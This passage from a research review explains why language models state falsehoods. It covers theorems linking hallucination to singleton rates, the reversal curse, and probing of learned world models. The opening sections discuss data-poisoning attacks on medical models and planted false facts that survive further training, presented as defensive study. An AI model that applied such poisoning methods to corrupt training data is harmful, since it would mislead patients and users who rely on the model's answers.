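Such errors could do serious harm in medicine. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues concluded that medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks. Tian and Rizoiu note that the study's evaluation included a blinded clinical review of how harmful the generated passages were, which can reveal damage that a test of isolated facts would miss.

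### Do scale and later training remove the damage?

Experiments by Mohri and colleagues support the common expectation that a large enough model, or enough further training, can overcome bad data when that data is junk. The researchers expect falsehoods to have a different effect. They suggest that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They argue that extra text of a different kind is harmless because a large model can keep it separate, whereas a false statement gives the wrong answer to a question someone will ask.

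They argue that raw web text is usable because it contains few such statements. To check, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model classify the pages. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. This very small check of textbook subjects gives little reassurance about health myths or conspiracy theories.

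In the experiments on false capitals, larger models were only sometimes less affected. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the shift towards the false card shrank from 14.4 points in the smallest model to 3.1 in one six times as large, but the much larger Gemma 2 shifted by 10.3. When asked directly, models of every size almost always preferred the false capital. Coherent errors also persisted in even the largest models that Krestnikov trained.

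Further training on unrelated text didn't remove the false capitals either. After 2,048 more training steps on text that left out the affected countries, a Qwen model began its answer with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Tian and Rizoiu also cite earlier work in which some effects of false pretraining text survived fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences. In the bushfire study, the false number appeared in 3 of 48 replies after further training, down from 22. But wrong decisions in cases that depended on the number being small rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong, so some of these errors had another cause.

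Training on the true statements works better, at least for direct questions. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they picked the true card only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance, while control models with the same extra training did so 88.4% of the time. The corrected models also rarely picked the false capital, and their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. This result comes from three runs of one small model, and in other model families the extra training also damaged the controls.

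Models did much better when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and still picked the true card in 82.7% of games.

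## Why would error-free training data still produce false statements?

Deleting every false statement from a corpus would remove the myths and planted errors that a model might copy, but it would not add missing facts. For example, someone's birthday may appear only in an obituary that isn't in the training data. A model that has learned to complete sentences about birthdays will still complete one about that person, usually with a wrong date. Kalai and Vempala, and later Kalai and colleagues, proved minimum error rates for models that learn only from true statements and predict text well.

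### What "perfect data" could mean

"Perfect data" can refer to at least five properties, and a corpus may have some of them without the others.

| Property | A corpus that lacks it | Do the theorems assume it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | A forum names Sydney as Australia's capital | Yes |
| Every truth that users need is present | No document gives a minor painter's birthday | No |
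| Each fact appears in enough wordings | One obituary gives a date, in one form of words | No. The 2024 theorem lets a fact have many wordings, and the 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts gives each fact only one |
| The prompts resemble users' questions | No text asks whether a pound of lead outweighs a pound of feathers | Yes, in the 2025 theorem |
| The text admits ignorance wherever the model is ignorant | A biographer states a date that the model has never seen | No |

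Error-free data is guaranteed to have only the property in the table's top row. The theorems therefore cover training data that is entirely true but finite. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be worded in many ways or when users' prompts differ from the training prompts. Different prompts won't always lead to more errors, though. If users ask only about capital cities, a model may make fewer errors than the theorem predicts for its training prompts.

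No writer could supply the property in the bottom row in advance. Biographers write down what they know, but the questions a model can answer correctly depend on which documents were in its training data. A developer could test a finished model and write "I don't know" after each question it gets wrong, but those examples would suit only that model, and training on them would be a form of post-training.

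### Facts that no rule predicts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can get new cases right. An arbitrary fact doesn't follow from anything else in the text. Their example is who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If the training data doesn't contain such a fact, the model can only guess.

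How often a model has to guess depends on the missing mass, the share of the training distribution made up of statements absent from the training sample. Nobody can measure this share directly because those statements are missing, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the sample.

Suppose a sample has ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give a film star's, and the other two give the birthdays of two private citizens. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so Turing's estimate is that 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be new. (Half of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people.)

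To see why this works, remove one of the ten statements at random. The chance that the other nine don't contain the same fact is two in ten, because only a singleton disappears completely. The singleton rate therefore estimates how often one more statement would be new to a sample that is one statement smaller. If fact $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected missing mass after $N$ examples and the expected singleton rate are

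$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1},$$

and they differ by at most $1/N$. By a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier work, the estimate from 100 million examples is within 0.06 percentage points of the true missing mass with at least 99% probability.

Kalai and Vempala's argument then has four steps:

1. If 20% of the training statements are singletons, about 20% of the training distribution consists of facts that the model has never seen.
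2. A calibrated model matches that share, so about 20% of the statements it writes on the subject are not in its training data.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true.
4. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

"Calibrated" here refers to claims rather than words. An old-fashioned model that looks only at the last two words can be calibrated word by word and still write mostly gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala compare the probabilities of whole pieces of information, however the text words them. Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

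$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of facts, $H$ is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind, and $n$ is the number of training documents. For lunches, $F/H$ is tiny because the possible lunches that nobody ate vastly outnumber the ones that somebody did. If half of all posts about lunch are singletons, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

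The same bound is nearly useless for birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. The minimum falls below zero unless more than 82% of the statements are singletons. The 2025 theorem largely removes this weakness and also allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know".

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues obtain the newer result by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their hypothetical test of judgment, half of the statements come from the error-free training distribution, and half are drawn uniformly from the set $E$ of all plausible falsehoods.

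Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods, and as invalid otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), let $\text{err}$ be the probability that it writes a falsehood, and let $V$ be the set of valid statements. Then every model satisfies

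$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above its threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the model marks every date as invalid. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

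The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test.

- **The model marks a falsehood as valid.** It must then write this falsehood with a probability above $1/|E|$. The same falsehood makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
- **The model marks true statements as invalid.** Suppose these statements have a total probability of $m$ in the training distribution, so they make up $m/2$ of the test. By the definition of $\delta$, the model gives everything below its threshold a total probability of at least $m - \delta$. The true statements there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The remainder falls on falsehoods.

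Adding the two cases gives the bound. Nothing in the proof depends on the design of the network.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The bound would be worthless if $\delta$ were usually large, since a large $\delta$ cancels the other terms. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy loss keeps it small. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the model's threshold. Multiply the probabilities of all the statements in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the expected loss becomes

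$$L(s) = -p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 - q(A) + s\,q(A)\big),$$

where $p(A)$ and $q(A)$ are the total probabilities that the training distribution and the model give to $A$. At $s = 1$ the slope of this curve is $q(A) - p(A)$, which is $\delta$ apart from its sign. Whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, some small change in $s$ therefore lowers the loss.

For example, if the training distribution gives $A$ a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.5, then $\delta$ is 0.1. Setting $s$ to 1.5 raises the model's probability to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.020 nats per statement. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it during training. The theorem doesn't prove this, but it is a plausible assumption, much like the one behind Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration.

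A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero. Developers with access to the training data can measure $\delta$ by comparing the share of real texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it.

### A hundred million birthdays

To get a number for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues imagine a set of questions whose correct answers nature has picked at random. For each question, the training text sometimes gives the correct answer and otherwise replies "I don't know", which counts as valid. For any learning method, with at least 99% probability,

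$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons, excluding "I don't know" replies, divided by the total number of training examples, $N$. $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know".

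For birthdays $|E_c|$ is 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta.$$

A well-calibrated base model should therefore give a false birthday in at least about 18% of its replies, even though its training data contains none. This minimum depends heavily on the number of examples.

| Training examples | Term that depends on $N$ | Minimum error rate with 20% singletons and $\delta = 0$ |
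|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% |

At 10,000 examples the result is below zero, so the theorem rules nothing out. With 20% singletons, it gives a positive minimum only above roughly 330,000 examples. The theorem has to cover every possible learning method, and its proof leaves a wide margin when $N$ is small, so a result below zero doesn't mean that models trained on small samples are safer.

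The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the paper's 2026 *Nature* version, describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. When it answers a question whose answer it hasn't seen, it picks one at random. Its error rate on birthdays is 364/365 of the missing mass, whatever the sample size. With 10,000 examples and 20% singletons, the missing mass is almost certainly between 9% and 31%, so the learner makes many errors even though the theorem gives no minimum at that sample size. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, only slightly above the 18.0% minimum.

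Adding "I don't know" answers to the same learner's training data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people asked about obscure birthdays answer "I don't know" half the time. When asked about a birthday missing from its training data, the learner also outputs "I don't know" half the time and a random date the other half. It has learned how often people decline to answer, but the birthdays those people didn't know are not the same ones that are missing from its data.

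Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing errors from the corpus and including abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations. Their theorem supports this for arbitrary facts that the training data rarely repeats. It doesn't show how many real hallucinations concern such facts, so it doesn't prove that the conclusion holds for most hallucinations.

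When the training text always gives a date, a model that favors "I don't know" has a higher loss than one that guesses. On an unseen birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 nats, while one that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats.

### How a model can avoid the errors

Kalai and colleagues note that models can abstain when they are uncertain, so false statements are not inevitable for AI systems in general. Their bound holds for every model, including those that never err.

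A model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free training data would write no falsehoods. But to match it on arbitrary facts, the model would need to have seen nearly all of them, and Kalai and colleagues consider the necessary amount of data prohibitive.

A model that only repeats its training texts also makes no errors. If the missing mass is 20%, the training distribution assigns those texts a total probability of 80%, while the model assigns them 100%. So $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. But the model would predict badly, because it assigns zero probability to a fifth of new text from the same source, making its expected loss infinite.

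A model that answers everything with "I don't know" predicts ordinary text poorly. A more useful system could combine a database of answers with a calculator and decline all other questions. It would still predict ordinary text poorly, because people write about many things that its database doesn't contain.

In each of the last three cases, the model avoids errors by predicting text badly. Worse prediction is acceptable in post-training because the model no longer has to minimise the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. In a talk about the theorem, Vempala said that there is no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero, although in practice many tests reward guessing.

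Changing how the software picks words may also help, since the bound describes a model that samples from its probabilities. If the text on obscure birthdays reads "I don't know" 10% of the time, the calibrated learner gives that reply a probability of 10% for an unseen birthday and each date only about 0.25%. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely reply, would therefore answer "I don't know" for every unseen birthday and still give the right date for every birthday in the training data. The bound still holds, because greedy decoding makes the output badly calibrated.

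A model will say "I don't know" instead of guessing an unfamiliar birthday only if the training text contains enough admissions of ignorance where the date would go. If the model writes the month first, the alternatives to "I don't know" are twelve months rather than 365 dates. People would then have to admit ignorance about 8% of the time to make "I don't know" as likely as any one month, but biographers hardly ever do so after "She was born on".

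### Errors about facts that the data contains

The singleton rate doesn't explain every error that a model could make after training on true text. Country capitals appear many times in a large corpus, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues report that models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles are more puzzling, because models have often invented them even though their singleton rate should be low. Authors publicise their work, so the same reference tends to appear on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers.

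Missing facts can't be the main cause there. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may not have enough capacity, since their parameters also have to store many other kinds of information. If so, letting a model look up references while it writes should help even if the database contains only its own training data.

The comparison with the "Is this valid?" test also covers these cases, because a model that can't represent the difference between valid and invalid statements will fail the test no matter how much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model treats them the same. If these are the only two options and both prompts are equally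 common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training text contains no errors.

Counting letters is a more recent example. In 2025, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume the two models had similar training data, and so attribute the failure to the model rather than to the data.

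Some questions are too hard for any model that runs in a reasonable time. For example, a training corpus could consist of messages encrypted with the same secret key, each followed by its correct decryption. Every statement in it would be true, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient program could tell the right decryption of a new message from a random one. A calibrated model that answers must therefore get nearly all new messages wrong.

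### Does any new statement carry the same risk?

The theorems use a simplified definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that a statement counts as a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework if the source of the training data has some chance of producing it. If the source is Wikipedia, a model counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This definition is mostly for convenience, as Kalai and Vempala note that they could define the facts separately, with more notation, and get the same results.

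The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true matters much more. Das and Srivastava keep this assumption and find that a model must make errors, whether or not it is calibrated, if it "innovates", which means that it gives some probability to statements absent from its training data.

Let $g$ be the total probability that the model gives to unseen statements, $K$ the largest possible number of facts, and $U$ the number of unseen statements. Each unseen statement then has a chance of at most $K/U$ of being true, so on average at most that share of the model's new statements is true. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

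$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; g\left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,U}\right).$$

If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, and the model generates a new statement 20% of the time, its hallucination rate is at least 19.6% with 95% probability. A developer therefore can't remove these errors just by making the model less calibrated. The model has to stop making new statements of this kind or get information from outside its training text, such as feedback on whether its outputs are correct, which Das and Srivastava suggest.

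They also conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates, because the number of training examples doesn't appear in their bound. But more data can still reduce how often a model innovates. As the sample grows, the missing mass shrinks, so a calibrated model needs to put less probability on new statements.

How fast this happens depends on the source. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the entities appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. The singleton rate can still fall, because it is the number of singletons divided by the total number of examples. If the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the corpus size, a corpus 100 times as large has ten times as many singletons and a tenth of the singleton rate.

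Das and Srivastava tested the link between generating new text and hallucinating, using simple word-counting models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. They labelled about 900 of the generated texts by hand and also had four language models judge the texts. For each judge, the error rate closely followed the share of texts that were new. But the judges only had to decide whether a text could be a review. The test therefore mostly counted implausible text rather than plausible falsehoods, so it is weak evidence about false facts in modern models.

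### When some unseen claims are likelier than others

In practice, some unseen statements are often more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model could learn the habit and describe next Tuesday's lunch correctly without having read about it. Partial clues also reduce errors. If the text narrows each unseen date to two equally likely options, a calibrated model that samples its answer is right half the time, so a missing mass of 20% leads to an error rate of about 10%.

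Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, build such clues into the theory. They point out that under Kalai and Vempala's original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything, because a new statement is practically always false. Their version adds a "frontier" of unseen claims that the training data makes more plausible without settling them. Each claim on the frontier has a probability between $a$ and $b$ of being true, and claims beyond it are as hopeless as before. If $D$ is the probability that the model states a new truth and $W$ the probability that it states a falsehood from the frontier, both averaged over what the data leaves uncertain, then

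$$\frac{a}{1-a} \;\le\; \frac{D}{W} \;\le\; \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, a model makes between 0.43 and 1 discoveries for every false claim from the frontier. Only claims that are already nearly certain would give a much better ratio.

The singleton rate also limits the number of discoveries. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's new claims that fall beyond the frontier. Under some further technical conditions, and ignoring miscalibration and the small terms,

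$$a\,(1-\rho)\,\text{sr} \;\le\; D \;\le\; b\,\text{sr}.$$

If the singleton rate is 20% and $\rho$ is 0.4, the same values of $a$ and $b$ give a discovery rate between 3.6% and 10%. A model trained on a corpus with many singletons can therefore make more errors and also more discoveries.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. In one task, the models had to name an exact material from a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal structure with its composition hidden. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the other, the models had to propose a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation.

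In both tasks and both models, a higher singleton rate led to more correct answers. In a further test of gpt-oss-20b on materials held back from the 2024 database, the model proposed more correct new materials and more wrong ones as the singleton rate rose. The benefit remained when every training set contained the same number of different chemical systems, so it wasn't just due to variety. Repeating the training data three or five times made calibration worse and removed the benefit, as the theory predicts.

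These experiments do not closely match the setting of the theorems. In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of elements that occurred in one training example, not a single fact. The models had also received a lot of other training beforehand. Because only an exact match counted as correct, some proposals marked wrong may be real materials that meet the requirements. Still, treating every new statement as a random guess is too pessimistic in fields where the data has structure a model can learn.

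### Generation in the limit

Another branch of theory studies whether a program that sees only correct examples can eventually produce new correct ones without making mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a model of this problem that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a "language", an infinite set of strings, from a collection given to the program. The opponent reveals the language's strings one by one, and after each one the program must output a string from the language that hasn't been revealed. The program succeeds if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

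Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list, even when the program can never identify which language the opponent picked. For example, suppose each language consists of all the multiples of some whole number. Once the opponent reveals 12, every multiple of 12 must belong to the language, whatever the secret number is, so the program can safely continue with 24, 36 and so on.

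This doesn't contradict the theorems about birthdays, because multiples follow a rule, while one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. The program also doesn't have to reproduce the frequencies of the strings, so it can stick to a safe part of the language. For example, if the secret number is 3, it can give only multiples of 12, which are a quarter of the correct answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method could cover a vanishingly small share of the language. A later method always covers at least half in the long run, which is the best possible guarantee because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

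Panigrahi and colleagues consider collections that are too large for a numbered list. For every error rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a collection for which that is the lowest rate a program can achieve. For one collection, an opponent who chooses the worst case can prevent any given program from ever producing a correct new string. All the examples that the programs see are correct. But the results concern endless sequences and a worst-case opponent, so they don't give an error rate for a model trained on a finite corpus.

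## What errors remain when models are trained on clean data?

Researchers can build a corpus in which every statement is true by generating it from a database, a street map or a set of invented biographies. They know exactly what the training data contains, so they can rule out copied falsehoods as the cause of the model's errors. The theorems about singletons concern facts that are missing or rare in the data, but models trained on these corpora also make errors about facts that appear many times.

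### Facts the model never saw, or saw and did not retain

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models on a database in which each entry links a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its songs. They turned each entry into one short string, so the training text contained no paraphrases and each fact appeared once per pass through the data. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the database didn't list it for that subject and relation, so the test measured agreement with the database rather than truth.

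The largest model had 1.6 billion parameters. After many passes through about 6.5 million facts, it still gave a wrong answer about 5% of the time on facts it had been trained on. At a temperature of zero, the rate fell to about 1.5%, so sampling seems to have caused most of these errors. But many questions in the database have several right answers, such as who wrote a given paper, and the models named fewer of them at low temperatures.

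Every model had an error rate of at least 50% on facts absent from the training data. Most of these facts were arbitrary, such as birth dates and song titles.

The models needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest error rate on the training facts, whereas developers at the time usually made only one or a few. Training for that many passes eventually made the models worse on unseen facts. With ten times as many facts, models of the same size made more errors. But lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the 5% error rate on the smaller set. Models in the experiments with junk text stored one to two bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model could store about 250 to 500 bits per fact, which is more than a string of about 13 tokens should need.

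Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag hallucinations. Larger models made fewer errors, but those errors were harder to detect. These results don't give an error rate for current systems, which are much larger and train on text that states important facts many times in different words.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled the singleton rate by varying how unevenly facts recurred in the training data. More singletons led to more hallucination in both simple word-counting models and small neural networks. Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model give those examples too much probability and so worsens its calibration. Hallucination fell by up to 40% while accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the minimum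 error rate, and it suggests that removing every duplicate from a corpus may be a mistake.

### Facts stored but out of reach

A model can memorise a text and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. After pretraining on the biographies, the model could reproduce them almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

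| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| One biography, with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half of the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

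With one biography per person, most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model and more than a thousand passes through the text didn't solve the problem.

Probes of the model's activations suggest an explanation. When a model trained on one biography per person had read only a person's name, a probe could identify the employer about 2% of the time. The information became readable only just before the employer's name in the biography. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text, as in "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, and studied at MIT", rather than to the person. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't provide that context. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was nearly always right after the name alone.

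Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite important documents in several ways before pretraining. Not every document needs rewriting, since when they varied the biographies of only some people, answers about the others also improved considerably.

Training on paraphrases of a fact doesn't teach a model to recall it in reverse if every paraphrase states it in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each. For facts taught with the description first, as here, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name when prompted with the description.

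The training objective helps explain this. When a sentence gives the title before the composer, the model is trained to predict the composer from the title, but not the title from the composer. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on one direction stores nothing in the part of the weights that would hold the other. GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure isn't a general inability to reason backwards.

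Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The cause is less certain here, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

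### How far newer methods have closed the gap

One remedy is to train on the text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed each training string but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They explain that even the whole web isn't enough without such a method, because most facts are so rare that they may appear in only one direction.

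Other methods train the model to fill in gaps. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, placed a copy of each sentence with a word or name missing before the complete sentence. To predict the complete sentence, the model has to work out the missing part from what comes after it. On invented celebrities, a Gemma 3 model trained this way answered 45.0% of reversed questions correctly, compared with close to 0% after ordinary next-token training. BERT, an older model that sees the text on both sides of a gap, scored 86.4%. The Gemma 3 and BERT scores both fell to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

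Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models had probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than as one they could use in either direction. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts or for different facts about the same subject. However, the tests could have missed a more complicated connection.

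Current large models have much less trouble with reversal, but they still fail to retrieve many facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that came before it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

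The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model produced it in either of two tasks, both with helpful context, but it counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. The comparison between directions doesn't depend on these different standards. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the difference between directions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any model, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

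Gemini 3 Pro also stored rare facts more reliably than it recalled them. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited ones. For models like this, many errors about rare subjects may come from poor recall rather than missing knowledge, so adding more true text would not necessarily fix them.

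### Valid routes and a wrong turn

Some errors concern rules rather than individual facts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, all of them legal. The networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time.

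A high score of this kind can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 spaces in each column, played until the board is full. Because columns are seldom full, a program that picks them at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board.

To make the test harder, the researchers added detours. With a given probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

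| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A network trained on the shortest paths gets few examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks are just as truthful about the streets and cover many more situations, even though the shortest paths look like better data because a passenger would want a direct route. Networks trained on Othello games showed the same difference. One trained on random legal games handled forced changes almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

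Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, this map contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the network had not learned the true map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's activations and found that it had in fact learned a largely accurate map. They could reliably read the taxi's current intersection from the activations for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there. A probe could identify where a turn would lead for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections it had not been trained on.

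The network made errors when its signal for the taxi's current position was weak and other intersections interfered with it. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate in a difficult detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

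This changes the diagnosis for networks trained on random walks, but not for those trained on shortest paths. In the network trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and the network failed their detour test every time. They found that the choice of training routes mattered more than the network's design or training objective.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up by Vafa and three co-authors, tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits learns Newton's laws. The network predicted orbits well. If it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to learn a new task, working out the forces on planets, from a few examples, but it failed. The paper concludes that the network had learned shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than the underlying law.

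The follow-up found that Othello networks tend to treat positions with the same legal next moves as similar. The taxi network does the same with intersections, and Beckmann and colleagues argue that this can be useful. If it confuses two intersections where the same turns are legal, its next turn will still be legal, and it can often recover its position afterwards.

### True facts that are new to the model

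Fine-tuning a model on true facts it doesn't already know can make it less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether a pretrained model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts, all with correct answers. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it hallucinated more on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping the training early prevented much of this increase.

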